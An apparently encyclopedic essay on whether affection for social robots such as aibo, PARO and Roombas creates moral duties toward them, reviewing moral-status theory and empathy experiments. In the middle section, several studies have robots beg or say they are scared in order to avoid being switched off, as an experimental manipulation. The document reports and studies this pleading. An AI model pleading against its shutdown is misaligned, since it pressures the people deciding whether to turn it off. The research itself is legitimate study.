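# Do we owe kindness to social robots we feel affection for?

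## Social robots and the argument from affection to duty

A social robot is a physical robot that people interact with much as they might with a pet or another person. People who live or work with these robots often grow fond of them and get upset when someone hits, breaks or scraps one. Some conclude that they owe the robots kindness, or at least protection from harm. This conclusion seems odd, because the robots feel nothing. Philosophers, lawyers and robotics researchers have argued about it since around 2010, using terms that come largely from an older dispute about animals.

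### What counts as a social robot

Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, define a robot in the usual way, as an embodied machine that takes in information about its surroundings through sensors and responds through actuators (motors and other moving parts) to do some task. They reserve the term "social robot" for machines designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways. Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, includes any robot that people treat socially, even if nobody planned that. This wider definition suits the moral question better, because the argument starts from affection, and people can grow fond of a machine whatever its designer intended.

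Sony's robot dog, aibo, is the clearest example of a machine built to win affection. The first model appeared in 1999. The version Sony brought to the United States, for $2,899, moves along 22 axes, has small screens for eyes, recognises faces and reacts when someone praises it or scratches its head (Sony, 2018). Its behaviour depends on how its owner treats it, so no two end up alike. A Sony executive called it "designed to connect with its owners on an emotional level". In Japan, the company also promised that aibo would return its owners' affection. *Sony's new Aibo pet robot goes on sale tonight in Japan* (Lawler) quotes Sony's claim that aibo would provide a household with "love, affection, and the joy of nurturing". Sony was still releasing new colours more than five years after the American launch (Sony, 2024).

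PARO is a robot baby harp seal for patients, many with dementia. Its designer, Takanori Shibata, has worked on animal-like therapy robots since 1993, according to *PARO*, a profile by Japan's space agency, JAXA. PARO went on sale in 2005, and the US Food and Drug Administration certified it as a medical device in 2009. The aim was to provide the calming effect of animal therapy without the allergies, infections or animal's moods. Shibata chose a seal because few people know how a real one moves, whereas people familiar with cats would find a robot cat disappointing. Nagoya University's *Meet Paro, the robot baby seal* describes how PARO flaps its flippers and cries out when someone turns it upside down, until that person rights it.

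The Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, has no face, and Nyholm et al. compare it to a hockey puck or a beetle. Sweeney thinks its designers never intended it to become a household pet, but it became one in many homes. Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007), in *My Roomba Is Rambo*, found that owners developed an intimacy with the machine and got more pleasure from cleaning as a result. Popular Science's *Emotional Attachment To Roombas Suggests Humans Can Love Their ‘Bots* (2010) reports that, of 30 committed users studied at Georgia Tech, two-thirds had named their Roomba and half had given it a gender. Some cleaned the house before running the Roomba.

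People also respond to robots they don't know. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of robots under attack, and the robot's likeness to a human determined whether viewers gave it moral consideration. A participant in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) said, "I did irrationally feel bad for it." Whether that feeling was irrational is part of the dispute.

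### The family's dog

Imagine a family that has had a robot dog for five years. It meets them at the door, and the younger child can't remember the house without it. If someone hits it, a sensor makes it whimper, but it feels nothing. A visitor who knows all this wants to kick it for fun.

Most people would want the visitor to stop, and they could give several reasons. The dog was expensive. The children would cry. A grown man who kicks a whimpering thing for his own amusement is not someone to invite back. But none of these reasons is about what anyone owes the dog. The affection argument is:

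1. People feel affection for some robots.
2. Whoever feels affection for a thing owes it kindness and protection from harm.
3. So people owe kindness and protection from harm to the robots for which they feel affection.

Affection here means a warm feeling for a particular thing, which includes caring how things go for it. It may grow into attachment, a lasting bond that shows in distress at the thing's loss. Empathy is feeling with another, or in response to what another seems to feel. Sweeney uses empathy to distinguish robots from other treasured objects. People are attached to wedding rings and favourite bicycles, and are sad when these are damaged, but nobody empathises with a bicycle. The second step of the affection argument is about any "thing", whether or not we empathise with it, so it covers the bicycle too, unless fondness for a bicycle lacks something that fondness for the dog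 has.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two steps has to accept the third. Step 1 is a psychological claim that few people dispute. Step 2 is the moral claim, and its supporters seldom state it so bluntly. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab with a background in law, comes close in a paper that Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) quotes. She wrote that if society wants to protect animals regardless of their capacities, "because of our personal attachments ...", then it may well want to protect social robots on the same terms. Read strictly, this is a conditional prediction about what a society might want, and turning it into a duty requires adding something like step 2.

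Many people accept step 1 but not the steps that follow. In Sweeney's account of the debate, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson treats people's readiness to bond with robots as a warning about which robots to build. Sweeney herself holds that robots are tools, and that people's feelings for them may make the tools work better but are not a direct sign that a robot deserves moral consideration.

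### Owing something to a thing

Step 2 is the claim that people owe something *to* the robot. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) illustrate this with a car and a cat. Someone may have a duty to treat a car well, but he owes that duty to the car's owner, whereas he owes it to the cat itself to treat it well.

The difference is that the cat has moral status, which means it matters morally for its own sake. (Moral status is also called "moral standing", and a being that has it is a moral patient.) A direct duty is owed to the thing itself, so breaking it wrongs that thing. An indirect duty is also about how to treat a thing, but it is owed to somebody else or to oneself. DeGrazia and Millum, in *Moral Status*, say that a thing has moral status if moral agents have obligations about how they treat it and have those obligations for its sake. If a vandal does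 wrong by wrecking a working car, she wrongs the people with a claim on the car, not the car itself.

DeGrazia and Millum think the things that pass this test are the sentient ones, those capable of experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. They argue that a being with moral status must have interests, meaning that things can go better or worse from its own point of view, and that only a being that can feel has such a point of view. Schwitzgebel and Sebo assume only that sentience together with agency, the ability to act on one's desires, is enough for moral status, and they invite readers to substitute another theory. Jaworska and Tannenbaum, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, observe that people ask whether even trees, ecosystems and mountains have moral status. So the claim that nothing without sentience has moral status is a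 popular theory, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "moral status".

The working assumption is that the family's robot dog, like aibo, PARO and the Roomba, cannot suffer. Some philosophers expect sentient machines soon, and a few doubt that anyone can be sure whether present machines are sentient. But the assumption is also why the affection argument is needed. If the dog felt the kick, its pain would be reason enough to stop the visitor, whether or not the family was fond of it. Darling accepts the assumption in the RSPCA's *Do we love robots more than animals?*: "even though robots can't feel, we feel for them."

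The philosopher Tom Regan described nearly the same scene with a real dog. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, an essay on the Animals Voice website, a neighbour kicks someone's dog. On what Regan calls indirect duty views, the neighbour has wronged only the owner, by upsetting her and damaging her property. He has wronged the dog no more than a man who smashes a windshield wrongs the car. People therefore have duties "regarding" the dog but none "to" it. Regan thought such views indefensible, and wrote that no rational person would try to rescue them by saying that the dog feels nothing and is as unaware as the windshield. A rational person may well say that about a robot dog. The affection argument therefore needs a different basis from the capacity to feel, which Regan relied on to defend animals.

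### Three readings of the second step

Step 2 has at least three readings. They differ on whether the visitor, who feels no affection for the dog, has a duty to be kind to it.

Affection might be evidence of moral status. People respond to a robot dog as they would to something that matters, and perhaps they are noticing a fact about it, just as people who loved their dogs noticed something missed by philosophers who denied animals any moral standing. In a 2022 paper on empathic responses to robots, whose abstract is on PhilArchive, Simon Balle begins by asking whether people who treat robots as moral patients have wrongly over-identified with a machine, or whether their spontaneous response indicates that robots are moral patients. If it does, the robot dog had its status before anyone grew fond of it, and a visitor has the same duty to it as the family. The argument therefore depends on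 how reliably affection indicates moral status.

Affection might instead create the duty, somewhat as making a promise creates a duty to keep it. Philosophers call this a special duty: a duty to a particular individual that arises from a relationship, a promise or a role. Jaworska and Tannenbaum distinguish special duties from moral status. Every moral agent has a reason not to kill a child because of the child's status, and the child's parent has a further reason because she is its parent. If the family's duty to the dog comes from their affection, the visitor, who feels none, has no such duty. The argument then doesn't show that it is wrong for him to kick the dog, which is the case that prompted it. A defender could add that people should respect one another's special duties, but then the visitor seems to owe his restraint to the family rather than to the dog.

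The third possibility is that the relationship itself gives the dog its standing, a view developed by the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel and known as the relational view. Coeckelbergh (2010), in *Towards a social-relational approach*, treats humans and robots alike as "relational entities whose identity depends on their relations with other entities". He also suggests, in a passage that Sweeney quotes, that people can stay agnostic about what goes on inside a machine and attend to their interaction with it. On this view, five years in the kitchen have changed what the dog is, and changed the family too. It is harder to say what the visitor owes the dog. If its standing is like the cat's, he has the same duty to it as everyone else, but if that standing holds only within the household, it gives him no duty.

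Some positions don't fit a single reading. Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, argues that empathising with a robot already means engaging with it as something that has experiences, so people owe it at least "minimal" moral consideration. Quick presents this as close to the relational view but distinct from it. The readings are even harder to tell apart in ordinary talk, where a child who says the dog is part of the family could mean any of them.

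### Duties about the dog that people owe to someone else

A person who rejects every version of step 2 can still tell the visitor to stop, on the grounds that his duty concerns the dog but is owed to someone other than the dog. He might owe it to the family, who would be upset, or to other people or animals, if kicking lifelike things makes people more willing to kick living ones. He might even owe it to himself. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2019) takes this last view, arguing that deepening relationships with robots oblige people to treat them humanely "for the sake of our own moral character".

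DeGrazia and Millum discuss a close parallel, the sacred object. They doubt that a shrine or an idol has moral status. But if someone holds it sacred, that gives her a reason to treat it with care, and her interests may give everyone else a reason too. Nearly the same argument applies to a beloved robot, even if the robot has no moral status.

An indirect duty falls short of the affection argument's conclusion that people owe something to the robots themselves. Direct and indirect duties may call for much the same behaviour in daily life, so it takes an unusual case to separate them. DeGrazia and Millum describe someone who beats a wild bird to death where no other person will ever find out. They argue that the act is still wrong and that, since it has upset nobody and damaged nobody's property, the wrong must be to the bird. The same test works on the robot dog. Suppose the family has died,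 the house is empty, and the visitor kicks the dog with nobody to hear it whimper. Anyone who thinks he still wrongs the dog, and is not just worried about him, believes in a direct duty to it.

### Kindness, manners and law

According to the affection argument, we owe kindness, which is more than leaving the dog alone. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines kindness as helping someone in need for that person's benefit, without seeking a return or any advantage for oneself. This definition makes the motive essential and seems to require a recipient who can benefit. Regan argues that a generous racist can be truly kind to members of his own race and still act wrongly, because his kindness is unjust to everyone else. So an act can be kind without being right, let alone a duty.

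Politeness requires less than kindness, since a person can be polite without wishing anybody well. Live Science's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life* mentions a woman who said "Excuse me" after bumping into her Roomba. She may have been fond of it, but good manners would explain the remark just as well. People can also handle a robot carefully without being kind to it. Some Roomba owners in the Georgia Tech research bought new rugs that wouldn't tangle the machine. Doing this for the Roomba's sake would have been at least an attempt at kindness, but they may just have wanted a clean floor, and an onlooker could not have told which.

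Legal rights are a separate matter from moral duties. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, explores whether people's tendency to project emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, modeled on animal abuse laws. A legislature could pass such a law to spare owners distress or discourage violence, and the law would apply even if robots cannot be wronged. Many countries similarly protect historic buildings from demolition, although buildings have no feelings.

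## What people feel for robots, and how it has been tested

Few people dispute the first step of the affection argument, that people feel affection for some robots. But most of the research cited to support it is about empathy. Affection is a feeling for a particular thing, and attachment takes time to form, so the best evidence for either would come from people who have lived with a robot. Someone can feel empathy without either, as when she winces at a stranger falling off a bicycle, and she can feel it for a robot she has never seen before and feels no affection for. Researchers can also produce empathy in a laboratory in half an hour, which is probably why they have studied it most.

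### Stories from outside the laboratory

The best-known case is a workshop that Kate Darling ran with Hannes Gassert at the LIFT13 conference in Geneva in 2013. They gave groups of people Pleos, robot dinosaurs about the size of a small cat. After the groups had played and done some tasks with the Pleos, Darling and Gassert asked them to tie up, strike and "kill" the robots. In Darling's account, which Sweeney quotes, many people refused, and some shielded a Pleo from members of their own group. One woman took out her robot's battery and later admitted, sheepishly, that she had wanted to "spare it the pain". The organisers could persuade the participants to sacrifice only one Pleo, and most people giggled nervously as it whimpered and broke.

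Everyone there knew that the robot was only simulating pain. They also knew that the organisers had bought the Pleos to destroy them, so respect for other people's property can't explain much of the reluctance. But this was a workshop, not an experiment. No comparison group got an equally expensive toy without a face, and the participants could see how everyone else was reacting. Sweeney adds that the word "kill", which applies to living things, may have encouraged people to treat the Pleos as alive. The groups had also played with their robots first, so they may have felt some affection as well as empathy.

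An American colonel in charge of testing a mine-clearing robot reacted strongly to it without being primed. The robot was built like an insect, and each time it set off a mine, it lost a leg and carried on with the rest. Sweeney takes the story from a 2007 Washington Post article by Joel Garreau, in which the colonel could not stand watching the "burned, scarred and crippled machine" drag itself forward on its last leg. He called the test inhumane and stopped it, even though it was going as planned. He was responding to the way the robot moved, and nothing in the story suggests that he had been fond of it.

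Some stories do describe attachment. Cynthia Breazeal, who developed the robot Kismet at MIT, reported "a sharp sense of loss" when the project ended and she had to part with it. Menne, who ran three experiments on emotional reactions to social robots, mentions press reports of people holding funerals for military robots and mourning the "death" of a robot dog. These people had lost a particular machine they knew, so their cases are closer to the family's than the colonel's is. But it is hard to tell what they missed. An engineer who parts with her robot also parts with years of work, and a funeral for a bomb-disposal robot could be partly a joke.

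### Videos, photographs and brain scans

Experiments can supply the comparisons that the workshop lacked. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) showed each participant one video of somebody treating a Pleo kindly and another of somebody torturing it. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, forty people watched the videos, and the robot purred and babbled in response to affection but cried and choked in response to abuse. The researchers recorded the viewers' physiological arousal and asked them how they felt. The torture video produced more arousal, more negative feelings and fewer positive ones, and viewers expressed concern for the robot.

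Some of the viewers had spent ten minutes with the robot beforehand and the others had never seen it, but this made no difference to their reactions. If the viewers had felt affection for a particular Pleo, those who had met it should have felt more, so the result suggests that the experiment measured empathy rather than affection. However, ten minutes may be too short for affection to develop, and the family has had its dog for five years.

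In *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI* (2014), the same group scanned the brains of 14 people who were watching someone treat a human, a robot or an inanimate object affectionately or violently. Brain activity did not differ between the human and the robot when the treatment was affectionate, but when it was violent, both the scans and the viewers' own reports indicated more distress for the human. A 2023 review, *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, cites this study as evidence that the brain responds in similar ways to humans and robots. But the affection argument concerns protection from harm, so the difference in responses to violence matters at least as much as the similarity in responses to affection.

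In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, to track people's responses over fractions of a second. Fifteen students looked at photographs of human and robot hands in everyday accidents, such as a knife cutting a finger, and at matching photographs with the knife a short distance away. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the painful scenes produced a larger response than the harmless ones for both kinds of hand. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, the painful scenes produced a larger response only for human hands, although the difference between human and robot hands was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Suzuki and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to take a robot's perspective. They acknowledge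 that their robot hand had the same basic shape as a human one, so the students may simply have been responding to a hand.

Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, showed 39 students ten human faces and ten robot faces, each either untouched or pierced by a needle. The students wore caps that use near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain. They rated the pierced faces as being in more pain than the untouched ones, and the human faces as being in more pain than the robot faces, but their brain responses to humans and robots did not differ.

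This finding doesn't show that the brain treats a robot's pain like a human's, because Chin and colleagues also found no difference between faces with a needle and faces without one. Their measurements didn't detect a response even to human pain. The needles were subtle, and the caps covered only the prefrontal cortex.

The survey that Chin and colleagues ran beforehand to choose their pictures may be more revealing. They asked 63 people online for words to describe what each face was feeling. For faces with a needle, "pain" was the most common answer for both robots and humans, and people gave it slightly more often for the robots (179 times, compared with 167). "Broken" was among the ten most common words for the robots but not for the humans, so at least some people were thinking of damage. Asking what the face was feeling somewhat encouraged answers about feelings, such as "pain".

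In every one of these studies that asked people to report on both humans and robots, they reported more distress over the human or rated the human's pain higher. People do seem to feel something when they see a robot under attack, but less than they would for a person. None of these studies measured affection.

### Asking people to do it themselves

Rather than just show people a video, several researchers have asked them to switch off or strike a robot and timed how long they took to do it.

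In the 2007 paper *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a robot cat 38 centimetres tall with a movable face. An experimenter in another room controlled the robot, which gave either good or bad advice in either a considerate or a pushy way. Participants were told that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When they went to do so, the robot begged to stay on. As they turned the dial to switch it off, the robot's speech slowed to a stop.

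All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off a clever, agreeable robot and 11.8 seconds to switch off a stupid, disagreeable one. Some argued with it first. The radio station KAZU (2013) describes a woman who told the robot, "Yes. No. I will switch you off!" and then left it on a while longer. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people saw the clever, agreeable robot as more alive. They also suggested that people were returning a favour, because the robot had helped them in the game. Each version of the robot had only eight or eleven participants, and the researchers advised great care in interpreting the results.

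In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching ...*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) let people choose whether to switch off a robot. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot pleaded with about half of them not to, saying it was "scared that it will not brighten up again".

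Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Eight of these 14 people said they felt sorry for the robot, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three said they left it on simply because they had the choice. A few said they were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong.

The results give little support to the idea that affection leads people to protect a robot. People liked the chatty robot better, and this liking was associated with more stress after the decision. But they were not significantly more likely to leave the chatty robot on, and liking did not explain how long they waited. Among those who heard the plea and still switched the robot off, people took 6.2 seconds on average with the chatty robot and 14.4 with the businesslike one. Horstmann and colleagues think the second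 group needed time to make sense of an emotional outburst from a machine that had until then only recorded their answers, so much of the extra hesitation may have been surprise.

A robot's show of distress can also lead people to put up with some boredom. For her doctoral research at Radboud University, Marieke Wieringa let people choose between doing a boring task and putting it off for as long as they kept shaking a robot. heise online's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?* quotes her as saying that most people had no problem shaking a "dumb robot" but chose the boring task once the robot made miserable noises. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot* reports that people also felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that feigned distress. Wieringa worries that companies could make money from these reactions.

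A story may have some of the same effect. In 2015, Darling, Palash Nandy and Breazeal asked people to hit a small robot bug, which had a name and a backstory for some of them. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, summarises the finding that people may be more hesitant to harm a robot with a personal history, though this may depend on their already being highly empathetic. A backstory would then be an easy way to get people to treat a robot gently. Because the story doesn't change the machine, there is reason to be cautious about taking their gentleness as a sign of anything in the robot.

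### What hesitation measures

A person who pauses for ten seconds before hitting a robot may feel sorry for it, but she may also be wondering who will pay for it. According to *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (Riddoch and Cross, 2021), Bartneck later acknowledged that he had no empirical evidence for treating a short pause as a sign of how alive the robot seemed, and that he had included the idea to stimulate discussion. Riddoch and Cross asked people why they had hesitated.

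The participants spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, which performed tai chi, mimed playing a saxophone and helped to write a shopping list. An experimenter then handed each person safety goggles and a mallet, explained that this Pepper would break safely, and asked them to hit it hard on the head once. The experimenter stopped anyone who stood up to do it, which most people did in less than 25 seconds.

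Riddoch and Cross analysed interviews with 65 participants, aged 18 to 83. Some people described feeling connected to the robot. Others had worried about the cost, doubted the mallet, needed a moment to take in such a strange instruction, or felt the experimenter's authority. One person could give several of these reasons. Timing people can't separate the reasons, so the times from the earlier experiments probably mix sympathy with all the others.

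Obedience makes the results hard to interpret, because it can lead a reluctant person to strike a robot, and the researcher then records no refusal. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bartneck and others that repeated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. With a robot in the stranger's place, everyone went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 per cent of people in the Milgram experiment it copied, even though they felt compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable. In another study, everyone obeyed an instruction to smash a small crawling robot with a hammer, and most of them giggled or laughed. Horstmann and colleagues read the laughter as a possible release of tension, but some people may just have enjoyed it.

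Being watched can also make people gentler. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, note that people in laboratories are self-conscious and want to make a good impression. In Horstmann's experiment the experimenter had left the room, but the participants could see the cameras, so we don't know how they would treat the same robot alone at home.

The wording of these experiments may also have affected people's reactions. Darling and Gassert told people to "kill" the Pleos, Bartneck and colleagues told them that iCat's personality would vanish forever, and in Horstmann's experiment the robot said it was scared. Each phrase describes the machine as something with a life to lose, and people heard it just before the researchers recorded their reactions. A fairer test might ask people to "power down the unit." But companies that sell companion robots don't use such neutral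 language, so the loaded wording may be closer to what owners hear.

### Which robots people think it wrong to harm

Surveys ask about moral concern directly. A robot's appearance affects the answers, but it is only one of the things that matter.

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, tested 11 features of artificial beings at once. They used a conjoint experiment, a market research method that estimates how much each feature matters by having people choose between descriptions that differ in several ways. Each of 1,163 people in the United States read 13 pairs of descriptions of "artificial beings" and said which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm.

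All 11 features affected which being people chose as worse to harm. The table shows how much some of them raised the chance that a being was chosen.

| Feature of the artificial being | Compared with | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements to a great extent | Not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 18.4 |
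| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | Not at all | 17.6 |
| Has a humanlike body | No body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | Not at all | 12.2 |
| Has a robot-like body | No body | 6.6 |

A robot dog would do well on expressing emotions and badly on moral judgement. Ladak and colleagues were surprised that friendliness mattered so much, because earlier research had emphasised the capacity for experience. They suggest that people see AI as a threat and reserve their concern for machines that seem to mean well. They were careful to write that a being "expresses emotions" without saying that it has them, so participants could respond to the behaviour alone or infer a feeling behind it.

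Participants had to choose one being from each pair, so even someone who thought it was never wrong to harm a machine had to pick one as worse to harm. The results therefore rank artificial beings against one another but do not show that people think it wrong to harm any of them. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody had to give anything up.

Other surveys come closer to that question. Summarising them, Ladak and colleagues write that most people do not yet explicitly regard AIs as deserving moral consideration, but that many somewhat support protecting them from cruel treatment. Banks writes that Americans generally oppose giving robots rights. These attitudes are compatible, since a person can want to stop cruelty to robots without thinking that anyone owes the robots anything.

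Banks's own survey shows how readily people can imagine a robot as a victim. She showed 442 US residents a video of one of three robots (a humanoid, a six-legged "spider" and a one-eyed machine that stayed in one place) and asked them to describe moral or immoral ways of treating it. Their answers ranged from damaging its body or corrupting its software to recognising it as a person and worshipping it as a god. But she had asked them to imagine such treatment, so their answers don't show that they believed robots can be wronged. Even if everyone in a survey sincerely believed this, they could all be mistaken.

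### Feelings that last

Hardly any of this research has followed people long enough to observe attachment. Emily Cross, who ran the mallet study with Riddoch, speaks of a "ten-hour rule". According to Robohub's *From robotic companions to third thumbs, machines can change the human brain*, this means that studies rarely go beyond about ten hours of contact, after which participants tend to get bored with the robot.

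Studies that send robots home with people don't last much longer. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socializing with a robot*, scanned the brains of 26 people before and after a week with a robot at home. In *One size fits all?* (2026), people spent at least 20 minutes a day for three days with Cozmo, a small robot that plays games and displays emotions. A bond like the family's could hardly form in that time, and if people usually get bored with their robots, such a bond may be uncommon even over years.

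The evidence for lasting affection therefore comes mainly from owners and builders, such as people who named their Roombas, and Breazeal, who built Kismet. This is enough for step 1, which claims only that people feel affection for *some* robots. It doesn't show how common the feeling is, because newspapers are more likely to report on someone who mourns a robot dog than on someone who lost interest in one after a fortnight.

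We learn more from the experiments about the visitor who wants to kick the dog than about the family. Like most of the people in the laboratories, he has no history with the dog. He might well feel a pang when it whimpered, and might even hesitate. But that pang is empathy, and step 2 gives duties to people who feel affection. To apply step 2 to him, a defender of the argument would have to extend it to anyone who feels such a pang, including the colonel, who would then have had a duty to protect a machine built to lose its legs.

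## Whether feelings for robots are mistaken, sentimental or a response to fiction

The colonel who stopped the mine-clearing test pitied a machine that felt nothing. His pity was real, but it may have been based on a mistake. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, argues that people who love robot pets are deceiving themselves. Other philosophers reply that such people are no more deceived than someone who cries over a novel. The affection argument depends partly on who is right, because a feeling based on a mistake is a poor guide to what we owe a robot.

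### When an emotion fits its object

Emotions involve seeing things in a certain way. Fear involves seeing something as dangerous, and gratitude involves seeing someone as having done us a good turn. An emotion is fitting if its object really is the way we see it, so it is fitting to fear a rockfall but not a harmless house spider. Whether an emotion is fitting is a separate question from whether it is useful or morally good. A hiker's fear of a dangerous drop is fitting even if it makes her freeze on a ledge when she needs to move. Amusement at a funny joke is fitting even at a funeral, where it would be cruel to laugh.

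To pity something is to see it as suffering, or at least as badly off. If a robot can't suffer, pity for it seems unfitting. The woman in Geneva took out her Pleo's battery to spare it pain, but there was no pain to prevent.

It is less clear how we see something when we feel affection for it. The family may simply find their robot dog funny and familiar and want to keep it in good order. They aren't mistaken, because it is funny and familiar. But affection also includes caring how things go for its object, and nothing goes well or badly for the dog from its own point of view. If the family wants the dog to be happy, they want something impossible. It is sensible to want it to keep working, but people want the same of a boiler they feel no affection for.

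Sparrow thinks the emotions appropriate towards a robot are the same as those appropriate towards a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee. In a footnote, he imagines people who raised their children alongside a robot pet and grieve when it "dies". He finds their grief understandable and perhaps even warranted, but thinks they are grieving for something that brought back happy memories, as a cheap watch or even a rock might.

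That is nearly the family's situation, but the account doesn't seem quite right even for keepsakes. A woman who loses her grandmother's ring wants it back, even though she still remembers her grandmother and a photograph might jog her memory better than the ring did. Attachment to a particular object can apparently be fitting even if the object feels nothing, and it needn't be only about memories. But she doesn't think the ring itself is worse off for being lost.

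### Sparrow's argument against robot pets

Sparrow was writing three years after Sony launched the first aibo, which the company's promotional material called "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". His target was the idea of giving robot pets to lonely old people. He argues as follows:

1. The most important benefits of owning a robot pet depend on mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
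2. So anyone who gets these benefits is deluding herself and indulging in sentimentality.
3. This breaks a weak duty that people have to themselves to see the world accurately.
4. So it is wrong to make robots that presuppose or encourage the delusion.

For the first premise, Sparrow looks at what people get from real pets. Stroking an animal can lower a person's blood pressure, and he concedes that a robot with fur and a warm body might do the same. But he values companionship most, and he thinks companions have to share experiences. A man can share a walk with his dog because the dog experiences the walk too, whereas a robot has no experiences to share.

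Sparrow accepts that a robot might produce all the same feelings in its owner, but he argues that this isn't enough, because we value such feelings only because we value the relationships they come from. He says romantic love for an animal does the lover no good, however much it feels like love. He doubts that "love" is the right word when the object is wrong, and suggests "infatuation" or "obsession". Taken strictly, this would make step 1 of the affection argument false, because what people feel for robots wouldn't be affection. But the family would still have those feelings, and we could still ask what the feelings oblige them to do.

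The second premise is that people who love robot pets are deluded. Although owners know that their pets are robots, Sparrow argues that nobody could love a robot pet as people love real ones without believing that it loved them back, so anyone who does must subconsciously hold mistaken beliefs. He calls the result sentimentality "of a morally deplorable sort", where sentimentality, in this debate, means misrepresenting the world in order to indulge in certain feelings.

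Sparrow says the duty to see the world accurately is weak because some self-deception is good for people. Those with an inflated opinion of their abilities, for example, often perform better. The duty matters when a delusion leads a robot's owner to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship, but even then he thinks it may be overdramatic to call the owner unethical rather than foolish.

He is harder on the people who make the robots. He asks us to imagine hooking our grandparents up to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are going to dances and skiing downhill, while they lie in a drab room in a nursing home. They would be overjoyed, but he expects few people to find this acceptable, even if the grandparents agreed to it. He doesn't object to giving an elderly relative a robot as a gadget, like a television or a spinning top. But he thinks that if she comes to treat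 it as a real pet, the giver has done her a disservice, and a giver who hoped for or foresaw this has wronged her.

The second premise is the weakest. People love newborn babies, tortoises and football teams without believing that they are loved in return. And the only evidence for the subconscious belief is the affection it is supposed to explain. That affection could instead be what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an "alief", an automatic emotional and behavioural response that can conflict with what a person believes. Someone standing on a glass floor high above a canyon may tremble although she is sure the glass will hold. Similarly, a man may coo at a robot seal without deceiving himself about what it is.

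The philosopher Russell Blackford replied to Sparrow in 2012, focusing on the duty to see the world accurately. He agreed that seeking the truth is a virtue but thought it allows exceptions. People already indulge in a good deal of minor sentimentality, and he saw sentimentality about robot pets as more of the same. Because it can exist alongside ordinary honesty, he thought we should be lenient about it. This also weakens the case against the makers, since it is hard to blame them for encouraging something harmless. But Blackford's reply doesn't help the affection argument, because he still treats the robot's feelings as an illusion, and an excusable illusion is no evidence that people owe the robot anything.

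### The paradox of fiction

Many people have cried over Anna Karenina, although they know that she never existed. The science fiction writer Gengen Kusano sets out the puzzle in a Japanese paper on robot ethics, 草野 (2022), *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ*, as three claims that all seem true but can't all be:

- Readers and viewers feel emotions towards fictional characters.
- To feel an emotion towards something, a person must believe that it exists.
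- Readers and viewers don't believe that fictional characters exist.

The philosopher Kendall Walton rejects the first claim. He treats a work of fiction as a prop in a game of make-believe. Children playing with a doll imagine that the doll is a baby, and readers use a novel in much the same way. In one of his examples, Charles cringes in a cinema while a green slime oozes towards him on the screen. Charles's heart pounds, but Walton denies that he is really afraid. Walton says Charles has "quasi-fear", which comes from his belief that the slime threatens him *in the story*, and he has no inclination to leave the cinema or call the police.

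Others reject the second claim. They think people can have genuine emotions about things they only imagine, as when a father feels sick at the thought of an accident that hasn't happened.

The puzzle about fiction has to change for robots because robots, unlike fictional characters, exist. Kusano points out that people's fear of a robot running amok would be genuine. But the robot's mind doesn't exist, so Kusano restates the puzzle for social emotions such as trust and gratitude, which owners seem to feel towards robots even though they don't believe that robots have minds. When a robot does something bad, he suggests, people look for the fault and fix it, and it is hard to imagine anyone forgiving a repaired robot, any more than a repaired clock.

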